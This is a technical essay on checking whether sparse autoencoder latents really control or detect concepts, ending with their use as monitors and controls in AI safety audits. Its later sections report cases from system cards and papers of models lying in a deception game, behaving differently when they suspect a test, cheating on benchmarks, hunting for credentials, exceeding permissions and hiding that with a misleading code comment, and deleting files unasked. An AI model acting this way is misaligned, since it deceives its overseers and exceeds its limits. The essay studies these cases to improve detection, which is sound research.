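The patch produces exactly the output for input 5, although the third unit has not changed. Removing v also eliminates the output, so running both insertion and removal tests would not expose the problem.

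Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small, using the "Mary and John" sentences. They used gradient descent to search an MLP layer (a part of the model that processes each token separately) for a direction that would change the answer. The one they found seemed to encode the order of the two names, but earlier research had concluded that this layer contributes almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions probably exist in every MLP layer between two components that pass a feature along, and that the model is unlikely to use them all.

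In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so even a sound direction will usually have a disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues check for an illusion by removing that part and patching along what remains. Wu and colleagues apply this check to the third unit of the tiny network, which everyone agrees is the right answer. Patching the whole unit gives 5, but patching along the remaining part gives 1.8, so a sound direction fails the check.

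That result depends on leaving the remaining part at its original length. Wu and colleagues mention that the original code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then gives 5 again. Rescaling therefore removes their objection, though they expect it to strengthen it. The misleading direction v gives 2.6 without rescaling and 5 with it, so neither version of the check separates the good direction from the bad one here. A real MLP layer has hundreds of outputs instead of one, so the check may work better there.

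Wu and colleagues also question the GPT-2 evidence. The patches in MLP layers switched the model's answer to the other name on at most 4.2% of prompts, which Wu and colleagues interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much the right name's lead shrank, and it can shrink substantially without changing the answer. The GPT-2 case is therefore a weak example of a false pass, but the arithmetic of the tiny network still shows that a false pass is possible.

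SAE latents are less prone to this problem than directions that a researcher optimises for their effect. An SAE trained on the tiny network would learn (1, 0, 1)/√2, the direction along which the activations vary. Nothing in training would favour v, because the second unit never varies. Makelov and colleagues also consider the problem less likely in the main activation vector between layers, where most of the SAEs in earlier sections were trained, than inside an MLP layer. But the risk grows when a tester searches a large dictionary for the latents, or combinations of latents, with the strongest effect.

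### Steering one concept and shifting others

An intervention can have a real effect, through pathways the model normally uses, and still change concepts other than the target. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured how much steering one concept changes others. They wrote a grammar that generates English sentences with four labelled concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They trained four types of SAE on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B activations from about 383,000 of these sentences.

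The latents looked well separated when judged by observation alone, since most responded to only one concept. But each concept was spread over many latents, and predictions of a concept kept improving as more latents were used, up to at least ten.

For each value of each concept, such as past tense, the researchers chose the latent with the largest estimated effect on a probe at the model's last layer. They clamped that latent at five times its maximum and recorded how the probes for all the concepts changed. Selectivity is the change in the target divided by the sum of the changes in the other concepts. These are the results for three of the four types, trained on data in which the concepts were almost uncorrelated:

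| SAE type | Pythia-70M, mean | Pythia-70M, highest | Gemma-2-2B, mean | Gemma-2-2B, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.16 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 1.21 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.75 |

The mean of 0.25 is low partly because the denominator is a sum. The four concepts have eleven values between them. If each value counts separately, the sum has seven to nine terms, and a selectivity of 0.25 means that the target moved about twice as far as the average unrelated value. The specificity measure used earlier divides by the mean change, so it would give a score of about 2. Most of these latents would therefore pass a test that measured only the target, but fail one that required a specificity of 3.

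Mueller and colleagues also steered with two latents at once. The combined effect on a concept was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. A tester can therefore predict the side effects of steering with both latents from the effects of each one, but the side effects still occur.

The experiment probably overstates how much these latents interfere with one another in normal use. Steering at five times the maximum turns small overlaps between directions into large movements. The selection method also favoured a strong effect on the target without penalising effects on other concepts. And the study measured effects with probes, not generated text, so the model might not have written noticeably different sentences. The probes probably did not cause the overlap, since each predicted its own concept well and did no better than chance on the others. The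 study still shows that a latent can respond to one concept and move several when a tester steers with it.

### Swapping Paris for Tokyo

The RAVEL benchmark scores the target and the side effects together. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues include in their suite, the model completes prompts such as "Paris is in the country of" and "People in Paris speak the language". The tester then replaces some of the latents' values on "Paris" with their values on "Tokyo":

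ĥ_new = W_dec [m ⊙ z_Tokyo + (1 − m) ⊙ z_Paris] + b_dec

The mask m has one entry per latent, which is 1 if the latent takes its Tokyo value and 0 if it keeps its Paris value. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. If the mask selects exactly the latents for country, the model should place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language.

The cause score is the share of target prompts on which the answer changes as intended. The isolation score is the share of other prompts on which the answer stays the same. The final disentanglement score is the average of the two, which makes 0.5 an important reference point:

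| Edit | Cause | Isolation | Disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Copy everything from Tokyo | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Change only the country | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Real results fall between these extremes. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents. Its cause score was 0.676 and its isolation score was 0.736, for an average of 0.706. Repeating the evaluation with different random seeds moved each score by about 0.02 but the average by only 0.001. The two scores must therefore have moved in opposite directions, so a report should give both.

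RAVEL is an interventional test in that the model runs on the edited activation and produces an answer. But Karvonen and colleagues choose the latents by fitting a mask to 7,000 examples, rather than by the latents' labels or what they fire on. Half of these examples reward changing the target, and half reward preserving everything else. A high score on the 3,000 other examples used for evaluation is therefore a result for the fitted group of latents.

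Such a group can succeed even if none of its members represents a single concept. Suppose the model changes its answer about an attribute when an edit moves that attribute's score by 3, and that swapping two latents has these effects:

| Latents swapped | Change in the country score | Change in the language score |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Latent 2 | 2 | −3 |
| Both | 4 | 0 |

Swapping both latents changes the country and preserves the language, as the tester wants, even though swapping either one alone changes the language and not the country. If 160 latents fire on "Paris" and another 160 on "Tokyo", up to 320 can contribute to the edit, so there are many ways for unwanted language changes to cancel like this. However, the mask has to work on many pairs of cities, so a combination that happens to work for one pair is not enough.

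### SAEs with frozen random parts

In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether RAVEL scores depend on an SAE having learned meaningful latents. They trained ordinary SAEs on 500 million tokens, and alongside them three kinds that could learn only in part:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random starting directions, so training changes only when the latents fire.
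- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training changes only the firing thresholds and the directions that the latents write.
- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

These are the average RAVEL scores over three training runs for one SAE design, with about 160 latents active at a time:

| SAE | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 19 | Llama-3-8B, layer 16 |
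|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.720 | 0.512 | 0.533 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.728 | 0.509 | 0.519 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.641 | 0.492 | 0.492 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.562 | 0.492 | 0.486 |

The paper's headline comparison, 0.73 against 0.72, is between the soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs at layer 12. The gap is far smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.04 to 0.05). The other two frozen versions scored clearly lower there. In the last two columns, every SAE scores close to 0.5, about what an edit that changes nothing would get. The frozen SAEs match the trained ones in those columns mainly because none of the SAEs does the task.

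The soft-frozen decoder is also only partly random, because its latents can easily move partway toward a concept direction. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any latent being able to align with a given concept direction is practically zero, but this is true only of exact alignment. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to it. Bal accepted matches in GPT-2 at 0.5. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the minimum cosine to 0.90 and 0.95, the highest possible cosine with a perpendicular direction fell to 0.44 and 0.31, and the RAVEL score fell to 0.712 and 0.681. These drops in score are within the noise, so a modest amount of learning seems enough for most of the score.

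Some learning does seem necessary to pass. Chanin shuffled the decoder columns of a trained SAE, so that its latents fired as before but wrote the wrong directions, and built another SAE with random weights throughout. Both scored 0.29 on RAVEL, while the original scored 0.70. They probably fell below 0.5 because Karvonen and colleagues leave out the reconstruction error in this test. Without that error term, an SAE that reconstructs the activation badly changes the model's answers to every question, which lowers both the isolation and cause scores.

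RAVEL can detect a broken dictionary, but at layer 12 it did not distinguish a trained SAE, whose directions were learned freely, from a soft-frozen one, whose directions stayed near their random start. Correlational measures had much the same weakness. For one SAE design, labels predicted when latents fired with a score of 0.88 for the soft-frozen SAE and 0.90 for the trained one. Good labels and a good RAVEL score together would therefore not show that individual latents carry individual concepts.

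### Scores that measure a probe

Two other benchmarks in the same suite ablate latents but never run the language model on the result. They need only the SAE, stored activations and linear probes.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a biased probe. Karvonen and colleagues train it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so the probe learns to use gender as well as profession. They then set the latents most associated with gender to zero and test the probe on balanced data. The score is

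SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_oracle − A_biased)

where each A is an accuracy on the balanced data and the oracle is a probe trained directly on profession. If the biased probe scores 60%, the oracle 90% and the biased probe after ablation 75%, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe for each of several classes, such as dentist, architect and attorney. The tester ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage:

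TPP = mean fall in the targeted probe's accuracy − mean fall in the other probes' accuracy

If ablating the dentist latents lowers the accuracy of the dentist probe by 30 percentage points and that of the other probes by an average of 5, the dentist latents contribute 0.25 to TPP.

TPP and SCR both set latents to zero and measure the effect on a probe. When a linear probe with weights w reads the edited activation, setting latent j to zero changes the probe's score by exactly −z_j(w·d_j), the latent's activation multiplied by its alignment with the probe. Tiwari and colleagues used this same quantity as a correlational criterion. A high TPP or SCR score shows that a few latents carry most of the information the probe uses, but it does not show what the model would write without them.

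Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy of the same model with random, untrained weights, and the SAEs for the untrained copy got higher TPP scores. They warn against comparing scores across models, because probes on the untrained copy start from a much lower accuracy. That is a fair reason not to rank the two models, but the result still counts against treating TPP as evidence that a model uses a concept, since the untrained copy had learned no behaviour that could depend on a profession.

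### Chanin's audit of the benchmarks

A benchmark of this kind could still be a good guide to whether a dictionary has found the right directions. To check, in May 2026 Chanin used artificial activations built from 16,384 known features. The audit covered 35 SAEs, in five designs and at seven levels of sparsity, each with 4,096 latents. It also included a perfect dictionary, which had the true directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and fired exactly when they occurred. Chanin measured each SAE's true quality by the average cosine between its decoder columns and the features they matched, and correlated the ranking by quality with the ranking by each benchmark:

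| Benchmark | 10 latents ablated | 100 latents ablated | 500 latents ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, features the SAE has room for | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, features the SAE has no room for | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Chanin treats ablating ten latents as the standard setting. At that setting, TPP scores were unrelated to true quality for the features an SAE could be expected to learn. They tracked quality better for rarer features that the SAEs were too small to include, where a useful score should show no correlation. SCR correlated reasonably well with true quality at the standard setting, but it ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 latents ablated, better dictionaries tended to get lower scores.

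These correlations depend on the artificial data. Chanin repeated the audit on three variants of it, changing how often or how strongly the features fired. On these, TPP correlated with quality at 0.65 to 0.77 for features the SAEs had room for. But each variant had only nine SAEs, including three deliberately broken ones and a perfect one, and such extremes make a high correlation easier to get. With the same extremes included, the original data gave 0.18. The −0.03 therefore doesn't hold for TPP in general, but a benchmark whose validity varies this much with the data is a poor basis for trusting a dictionary whose true features are unknown.

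Results on Gemma-2-2B were similar. In one comparison, when Chanin ablated 50 or more latents, the TPP scores of all four SAEs fell as training went on. With ten latents ablated, a single SAE's TPP score was small and noisy, with a standard deviation across five repeats equal to 39% of its mean. Both benchmarks did respond to severe damage, since shuffling the decoder brought TPP and SCR close to zero.

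Chanin could not test RAVEL against known features, because RAVEL needs a real language model that has learned facts about real cities. RAVEL's disentanglement score was among the most repeatable in the audit, but a repeatable test can still measure the wrong thing. It remains unknown whether a high RAVEL score indicates that a dictionary has recovered the model's own features.

### A control for each false pass

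Matched control latents, described earlier, catch general damage, and readouts for closely related concepts catch side effects. The other problems in this section need further controls:

| Possible cause of the pass | Control | Result that counts against the latent |
|---|---|---|
| The edit is outside the latent's normal range | Repeat the test at the latent's average and maximum on text with the concept, and with a random direction of the same length | The effect appears only above the maximum, or the random direction does as well |
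| The model repeats a few words | Mask those words before judging the text, and measure answers that don't use them | The score falls to the level of the unmodified model |
| The edit uses a dormant pathway | Compare how later components respond to the edit and to a real change of prompt | A component that does not respond to the real change produces most of the effect |
| A fitted mask combines many latents | Edit each selected latent alone, then all but that one, and fit the same kind of mask to an SAE with frozen random parts | Single latents have mixed effects, or the frozen SAE does as well |
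| The readout is a probe | Run the rest of the model on the edited activation | The probe's prediction changes but the model's answer does not |

The third control would have worked on the tiny network. When the input changes from 1 to 5, the second unit's contribution to the output stays at 0 and the third unit's rises from 1 to 5. Patching along v instead raises the second unit's contribution from 0 to 4, so it produces the right output through the wrong unit. In a language model, the tester can make the same comparison by recording what each attention head and MLP layer adds to the readout. Some mismatch is normal, because editing one latent changes less than replacing the whole prompt.

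The frozen SAE takes the most compute of the controls. Korznikov and colleagues needed about 12 hours on one GPU to train each SAE. The comparison is fair only if the frozen version is trained on the same data and with the same settings as the original. Developers of a new SAE can train a frozen version alongside it, but an auditor with a downloaded SAE may not have its training data. Shuffling the decoder columns takes seconds but is a much weaker control, because almost any trained dictionary will beat a shuffled one.

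If the auditor lacks the resources to test the members of a fitted group separately, the claim should be about the group as a whole. For example, the auditor could report that swapping a group of 40 latents changes the country that the model gives for a city on 68% of test prompts, but this result would not justify labelling any one of the 40 "country".

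## What each criterion supports in a safety audit

When an auditor reports that a model has a "deception latent", the reader cannot tell whether the latent is good for catching deception or for preventing it. And if the latent stays silent throughout the audit, a reader may conclude that the model does not deceive. These are separate claims, and each needs its own evidence:

| Audit claim | Evidence it needs | Evidence that is not enough |
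|---|---|---|
| Monitor: this latent flags transcripts in which the model conceals a mistake | Hit rate and false-alarm rate on inputs like those in deployment | An effect on the behaviour |
| Control: turning this latent down stops the concealment | A fall in the behaviour at the strength the deployed system will use, and a measure of side effects | Accurate firing, or an effect at some other strength |
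| Absence: this model has no mechanism for concealment | A search that would probably have found the mechanism if it existed | A concept without a matched latent, or a matched latent that fails its test |

### Monitors

A monitor reads the latent's value and raises an alarm when that value passes a threshold. The monitor does not change the model, so its errors depend only on when the latent fires.

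False alarms have to be very rare if the behaviour is rare. Suppose a latent fires on 95% of transcripts in which the model conceals a mistake and on 3% of the others. If concealment occurs in 1 transcript in 10,000, a million transcripts will produce 95 correct alarms and about 30,000 false ones. The same latent would look excellent in a test on 100 transcripts of each kind, with about 95 correct alarms and 3 false ones.

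Bal also recommends that any latent used for monitoring pass read-validation. In Bal's list of validation levels, a specific ablation effect establishes that a monitor "sees the feature". The neutrino latent is a counterexample. It picked out bright events well but had little effect when ablated, so it would fail Bal's requirement even though it would make a fair monitor for such events.

Bal's own experiment does not support the requirement either. The five inert matches would be useless as monitors, but checking whether they fire is enough to reject them without the ablations.

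A better argument for ablation is that it may help predict whether a monitor will keep working on unfamiliar inputs. If the model relies on a latent to conceal mistakes, the latent should also fire when the model conceals one in a new setting, while a latent that only tracks apologetic wording might not. But the model may use a different mechanism to conceal mistakes on inputs the ablation test did not cover. The auditor still has to measure the monitor's errors on new inputs, so ablation is useful supporting evidence rather than a requirement.

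The rest of Bal's advice is better supported. Bal recommends using a latent only to send transcripts for closer review, in addition to filters on the model's output, and never to trigger an automatic action. The false alarms in the example above are enough to justify these limits.

A latent can also affect behaviour but be a poor monitor. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* examined evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Four SAE latents linked to evaluation awareness, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content", had become more active on test scenarios during training. Steering against latents of this kind sometimes made the model misbehave.

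Anthropic then used the same four latents as classifiers on 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model. Among responses that did not mention testing, the latents separated good behaviour from bad only weakly. They did even worse using only activations on the prompt. The prompt-only test matters because activations on the response may reflect something the model has already written, which a text filter could also catch.

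### Controls

Someone who wants to suppress a behaviour needs to know what the intervention does at the strength they will use. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview shows why testing one strength is not enough. An early version of the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change, so it searched the system for them and finally tried to read them from another program's memory. A latent labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search.

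The researchers reran this transcript while steering with the latent in both directions, and both reduced the search for credentials. When they steered against the latent, the model did the task by ordinary means. When they steered moderately towards it, the model more often refused the task as unsafe. In some other settings, moderate steering towards the latent made the bad action more common, and refusals replaced it only at higher strengths.

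Anthropic suspects that such latents encode both the forbidden action and a negative attitude to it. The ten emotion vectors most similar to the latent were all negative, but this is weak support because the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13. Whether or not this explanation is right, an auditor needs the whole curve of effect against strength, because a test at one strength could show either that the latent promotes the action or that it prevents it.

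### Deception latents chosen by their effect

In *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, Lim, Leow and Chia (2026) selected latents by whether steering with them changed the behaviour of Qwen3-4B. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts the output of an MLP layer from that layer's input, so its latents describe what the layer computes. Each of the 100 prompts contained a secret word, an instruction to keep it hidden and then a request for it. They counted a response as deceptive if it did not reveal the word.

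They traced connections from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" towards the output, and kept a latent if steering with it flipped a prompt's outcome. This gave them 112 latents. They then steered with the ten that occurred most often and compared the results with 100 groups of ten drawn from the other 102:

| Steering with the ten most common latents | Secret kept at first, then revealed | Secret revealed at first, then kept |
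|---|---|---|
| Negative | 100% | 0% |
| Positive | 50% | 21% |

The selection guarantees that each latent can change the outcome of at least one prompt at the strength used. It cannot show how often latents labelled "deception" affect deception, because it excluded latents without an effect. Lim and colleagues also ran the final test on the same 100 prompts, so the results may be worse on new ones.

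The control latents came from the same list, so each had already flipped something, which makes them a demanding comparison. When the researchers narrowed the set to two latents, one for secrecy and one for obscuring information, negative steering made the model reveal every secret, compared with an average of 45.8% for 28 other pairs. This is evidence that the two latents have more influence than the rest of the list. But none of the controls came from outside the list, so the comparison does not show how much of the effect any strong edit would produce.

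The reported p-values, all below 0.001, are also smaller than the controls alone can justify. A result that beats all 100 control groups has a p-value of about 0.01, and one that beats all 28 pairs has a p-value of about 0.03. A lower p-value requires an assumption about how the control results are distributed.

The edits were also strong. Negative steering subtracted five times the latent's value, x, leaving it at −4x, whereas a removal test would set it to zero. Positive steering raised the latent to 6x and made the model reveal half of the secrets it had been withholding, the opposite of the intended effect. This could be a sign of general disruption, but the model must have kept some of its abilities, because a badly damaged model would struggle to reproduce a word like "xhf2l1jk".

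The bigger problem is the concept, because a model that keeps a password secret because its operator told it to is following instructions rather than deceiving. Turning these latents down made the model leak every secret it had kept, which few developers would want from a control on deception.

### Persona latents

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied how training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong advice, can make it misbehave in unrelated conversations. OpenAI compared SAE latents in GPT-4o before and after such training and found several that had become more active. One of them, the "toxic persona" latent, fires on the speech of morally questionable characters.

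Steering the original model towards this latent produced misaligned answers, and steering the retrained models away from it reduced them. These results are good evidence that the latent can be used to control the behaviour. The latent's activity also helped predict which retrained models were misaligned, but this is weaker evidence that it can be used to monitor individual conversations. The difference in average activity between two models can be obvious even when the latent gives many false alarms on single responses.

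Anthropic reports a similar latent in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which fires on the output of mystical-sounding and often harmful AI personas. Its activity on test scenarios fell during training. Anthropic interprets this as a sign of better alignment, but the evidence is only observational. The latent could have become less active because the model adopts such personas less often, or because training changed how the model writes in general.

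### Evaluation awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has done much more work on evaluation awareness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 synthetic scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave, for example by deleting evidence of payments it has received. The unmodified model never misbehaved, and in more than 80 scenarios it remarked that the situation looked like a test.

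They then steered against 14 directions, one at a time, at every token. Ten were decoder directions of SAE latents. The other four were contrastive vectors, each the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". All 14 interventions made the model mention testing less often. Several also led to misaligned actions, mostly in 1 to 5 of the 100 scenarios and in 8 or 9 at most. Steering with ten random latents at the same length led to no misaligned actions.

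The comparison with random latents makes this result fairly convincing, although the random latents match the length of the SAE latents but not that of the contrastive vectors. The size of the effect depends heavily on the scenario. The same kind of steering led to bad actions in at most a few of 50 runs in a test of research sabotage, and in none in a test of financial crime.

The researchers also adjusted the steering strength to get the largest effect that did not ruin the text. Because they steered instead of ablating, the experiment did not measure what the latent's own activity contributes in an ordinary run. In one response, a model steered against a contrastive vector for testing deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic acknowledges that the steering may simply have impaired the model's reasoning.

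Later system cards raise the question of whether steering affects only the concept it targets. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes that model's card as saying that suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased the model's cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from operators. The card gives two possible explanations. The model may be easier to misuse when it does not suspect a test, or suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse in any setting. If the second is right, the steering removes a safeguard that would still be present in deployment. Measuring how well the steered model recognises obvious misuse in prompts that nobody would take for a test would help to distinguish the two explanations.

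The cards include both observational and interventional evidence, some from SAE latents and some from other tools. The other tools include emotion and persona vectors, which are directions for states such as "relaxed" or traits such as "cautious" and are separate from the SAE's dictionary.

| Model | Internal state | Tool | Read or altered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Harmful AI personas | SAE latent | Read | Less active after training |
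| Sonnet 4.5 | Fake or suspicious content | SAE latent | Both | More active after training; steering against it increased several kinds of misconduct in longer audits |
| Mythos Preview | Guilt over wrongdoing | SAE latent | Read | Fired when the model emptied files that it had no tool to delete |
| Mythos Preview | Unsafe and risky code | SAE latent | Both | Steering in either direction reduced the search for credentials |
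| Mythos Preview | Positive emotions | Emotion vectors | Both | More active before destructive actions; steering towards them made such actions more common |
| Mythos Preview | Caution and rigour | Persona vectors | Both | Less active before destructive actions; steering towards them made such actions less common |
| Mythos Preview | Test awareness | Contrastive vector | Altered | Steering against it and related vectors increased cooperation with misuse |
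| Mythos 5.2 | Evaluation awareness | A judge's score of internal readouts | Read | Present and linked to a choice in 43% of audit transcripts |

The emotion and persona results are the strongest in the table because Anthropic ran both kinds of test and they agreed. The researchers cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive action, such as deleting files the user had not mentioned, and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" led to less deliberation and more destructive actions. In unsteered sessions, the same vectors were more active before such actions than before harmless steps. The researchers also tried SAE latents, but all three groups with reliable effects were emotion or persona vectors.

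Readings alone can still be useful. In one session, an early version of Mythos Preview gained permissions it was not supposed to have and made its code erase itself afterwards. The model wrote an innocent reason in a code comment, to keep later file comparisons clean, while latents for concealment and strategic manipulation fired. A monitor on those latents could have flagged what the comment disguised. But the researchers examined this session because they already knew about the misconduct, so it doesn't show how often the latents fire during innocent work.

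*claude fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card, similarly reports that interpretability analyses indicate a later model, Mythos 5, is aware that certain reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. This awareness need not influence what the model does next.

Errors in internal readings matter when an auditor relies on transcripts that the readings did not flag. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that internal readings suggested awareness of being evaluated in about 29% of audit transcripts. It concludes that behaviour in the other 71% is a more reliable guide to behaviour in deployment. That follows only if the readings miss few cases of awareness, which is a claim about detection that needs its own evidence.

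The figure for Mythos 5.2 has a different weakness because it comes from a judge's reading of the evidence and not from an intervention. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected evaluation awareness to a concrete choice by the model. That definition is worded causally, but no intervention tested the connection. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes behaviour.

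An auditor can estimate part of that effect without any latents. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. This quick test on one scenario shows that telling Fable 5.2 about the benchmark changed its behaviour there. It doesn't show which internal state was responsible, or how the model behaves when it works out for itself that it is being tested.

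### Why the "Secret Agenda" latents did not stop the lying

The best-known negative result on deception latents comes from DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads a minority faction and wins by being elected. Each model played the secret leader and received a transcript of five finished rounds. In the sixth round, the other players demanded to know which side it was on. All 38 models lied at least once.

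In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers adjusted more than 100 latents whose labels concerned deception, lying, secrecy or identity, each on a scale from −1 (suppressed) to +1 (maximised). The model played the leader of the slugs in a version of the game where the factions are snails and slugs, and it kept answering that it was a snail. The labels may have been wrong, the researchers may not have tried the important latents, or the test may have been too weak to detect an effect.

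The evidence for bad labels comes from a separate experiment on Gemma 2. Most latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" did not fire while the model lied, and only one, for secrecy in interactions, fired reliably. A latent can fire on stories about traitors but not when the model itself misleads someone, and the label "deception" would seem to fit a latent that responds to either. If the Llama latents were equally inactive, turning them down changed nothing, so it did not test whether deception latents affect lying. Their inactivity would not explain why turning them up also failed to stop the lies, but there is no reason to expect more deception activity to make a model honest.

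The researchers may well also have missed the important latents. They found their candidates by searching the labels of a dictionary with about 65,000 latents, so they tried less than 1% of it. The lie may depend on latents for playing a role or following instructions, since the prompt told the model to play ruthlessly to win. Ranking latents by gradient on the "Snail" logit minus the "Slug" logit would have found candidates without using labels.

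The test counted only whether the model lied, which would hide a fall in the probability of lying from 99% to 70%. It also used few trials and had no random latents for comparison. However, the sliders did work for other concepts. For example, turning down latents for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

The paper's appendix also contradicts its statement that none of the latents stopped the lying. Suppressing three at once occasionally stopped it, although the text became much less coherent. Maximising a latent labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to confessions. Maximising "People falling for deception or trickery" produced lies on prompts where the model had been honest, which is a small success for an insertion test.

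Bad labels and missed latents seem more likely, because a weak yes-or-no readout cannot explain the silent latents in Gemma. Either way, the result counts against building a control by searching labels for "deception", but it does not show that these SAEs lack latents that could control the lying.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts about insider trading and compared all the latents' activations between responses in which the model made the trade and responses in which it refused. The two groups of responses formed visible clusters, but the latents that differed most had labels such as "Trade execution code patterns" and "Quantity fields in structured data". These latents may only detect that a trade is taking place, which the trading records would show anyway. The study presents plots instead of error rates on new prompts,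 and the researchers did not alter any of these latents, so the result suggests a possible monitor but does not yet show that it would work.

### Claims of absence

An auditor who saw that nearly all of Gemma's deception latents were inactive might have cleared the model even though its outputs were deceptive at the time. Removal tests can also miss a real mechanism, because a backup latent or a badly chosen readout can hide it.

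How much a negative result should reassure anyone depends on how often the search succeeds when there is something to find. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has some mechanism. If the search finds 42% of real mechanisms and gives a false positive 5% of the time, the probability after a negative result is

(0.20 × 0.58) / (0.20 × 0.58 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.13

The negative result lowers the estimate only from 20% to 13%. A search that finds 95% of real mechanisms would lower it to about 1%. The auditor can estimate a search's success rate by training models to have a known hidden behaviour and giving them to a team that does not know what the behaviour is.

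Developers who make absence claims do not base them on latents alone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its models. It bases this argument on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, an analysis of how the company trained these models, and the company's alignment tests. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

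Outside reviewers can still be unconvinced. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR rated its agreement as "Uncertain" for the claim that the model cannot hide misaligned goals, partly because the model may recognise artificial test scenarios.

### One dictionary, four coverage figures

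Reports often summarise a dictionary by the share of concepts it covers, and that share depends on the criterion. In this hypothetical audit, the auditor looks for 100 safety concepts:

| Result | Concepts |
|---|---|
| No matched latent | 40 |
| Match passes removal and insertion | 25 |
| Match passes removal only | 17 |
| Match passes insertion only | 10 |
| Match passes neither | 8 |

The dictionary's coverage is 60% if a match is enough, 42% if the latent must pass the removal test, 35% if it must pass the insertion test, and 25% if it must pass both. An auditor could also report that 70% of matches pass the removal test (42 out of 60). If the report doesn't say that the 70% is a share of matches, readers may mistake it for the dictionary's coverage.

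Which of the four figures to use depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to suppress behaviours by ablation should start with the 42 concepts, and someone who plans to add a behaviour, such as caution, should start with the 35. Requiring latents to pass both tests would needlessly exclude some that work for the planned intervention.

All 60 matches are candidates for monitoring, including the 8 that pass neither test, and the auditor has to measure each match's errors on deployment inputs. If 30 of the 60 are accurate enough, the coverage for monitoring is 30%, which the auditor could not have predicted from any of the four figures.

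The auditor has no evidence of a working latent for 48 of the 100 concepts (the 40 unmatched concepts and the 8 double failures), but this does not show that the model lacks those concepts. The percentages also don't reflect how important each concept is. A dictionary that covers 42 minor concepts and misses deception may be less useful to an auditor than one that covers 10 serious ones.

### A reporting template

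A report on a single latent can fit in one table. The entries here are invented, for a latent matched to "the model conceals its own mistake":

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and dictionary | Exact versions of both, with the layer |
| How the auditor chose the latent | Highest F1 on 400 labelled transcripts, none of them used below |
| Detection | Fires on 88% of 200 transcripts with concealment and on 0.4% of 50,000 ordinary ones |
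| Expected false alarms | About 45 for each correct alarm, if 1 transcript in 10,000 involves concealment |
| Removal | Set to zero at every token, with the reconstruction error restored; concealment falls from 40% to 31% of 500 test prompts |
| Insertion | Clamped at its average value on concealment; the rate rises from 2% to 3% |
| Controls | 20 latents matched for firing rate and strength; removal leaves concealment at 37% to 41%, and insertion gives 1% to 4% |
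| Side effects | Removal lowers accuracy on coding tasks from 71% to 70%; the largest change on any other readout is 2 points |
| Not tested | Languages other than English; ablation together with similar latents |
| Monitor | Suitable for choosing transcripts to review, but not for blocking responses automatically |
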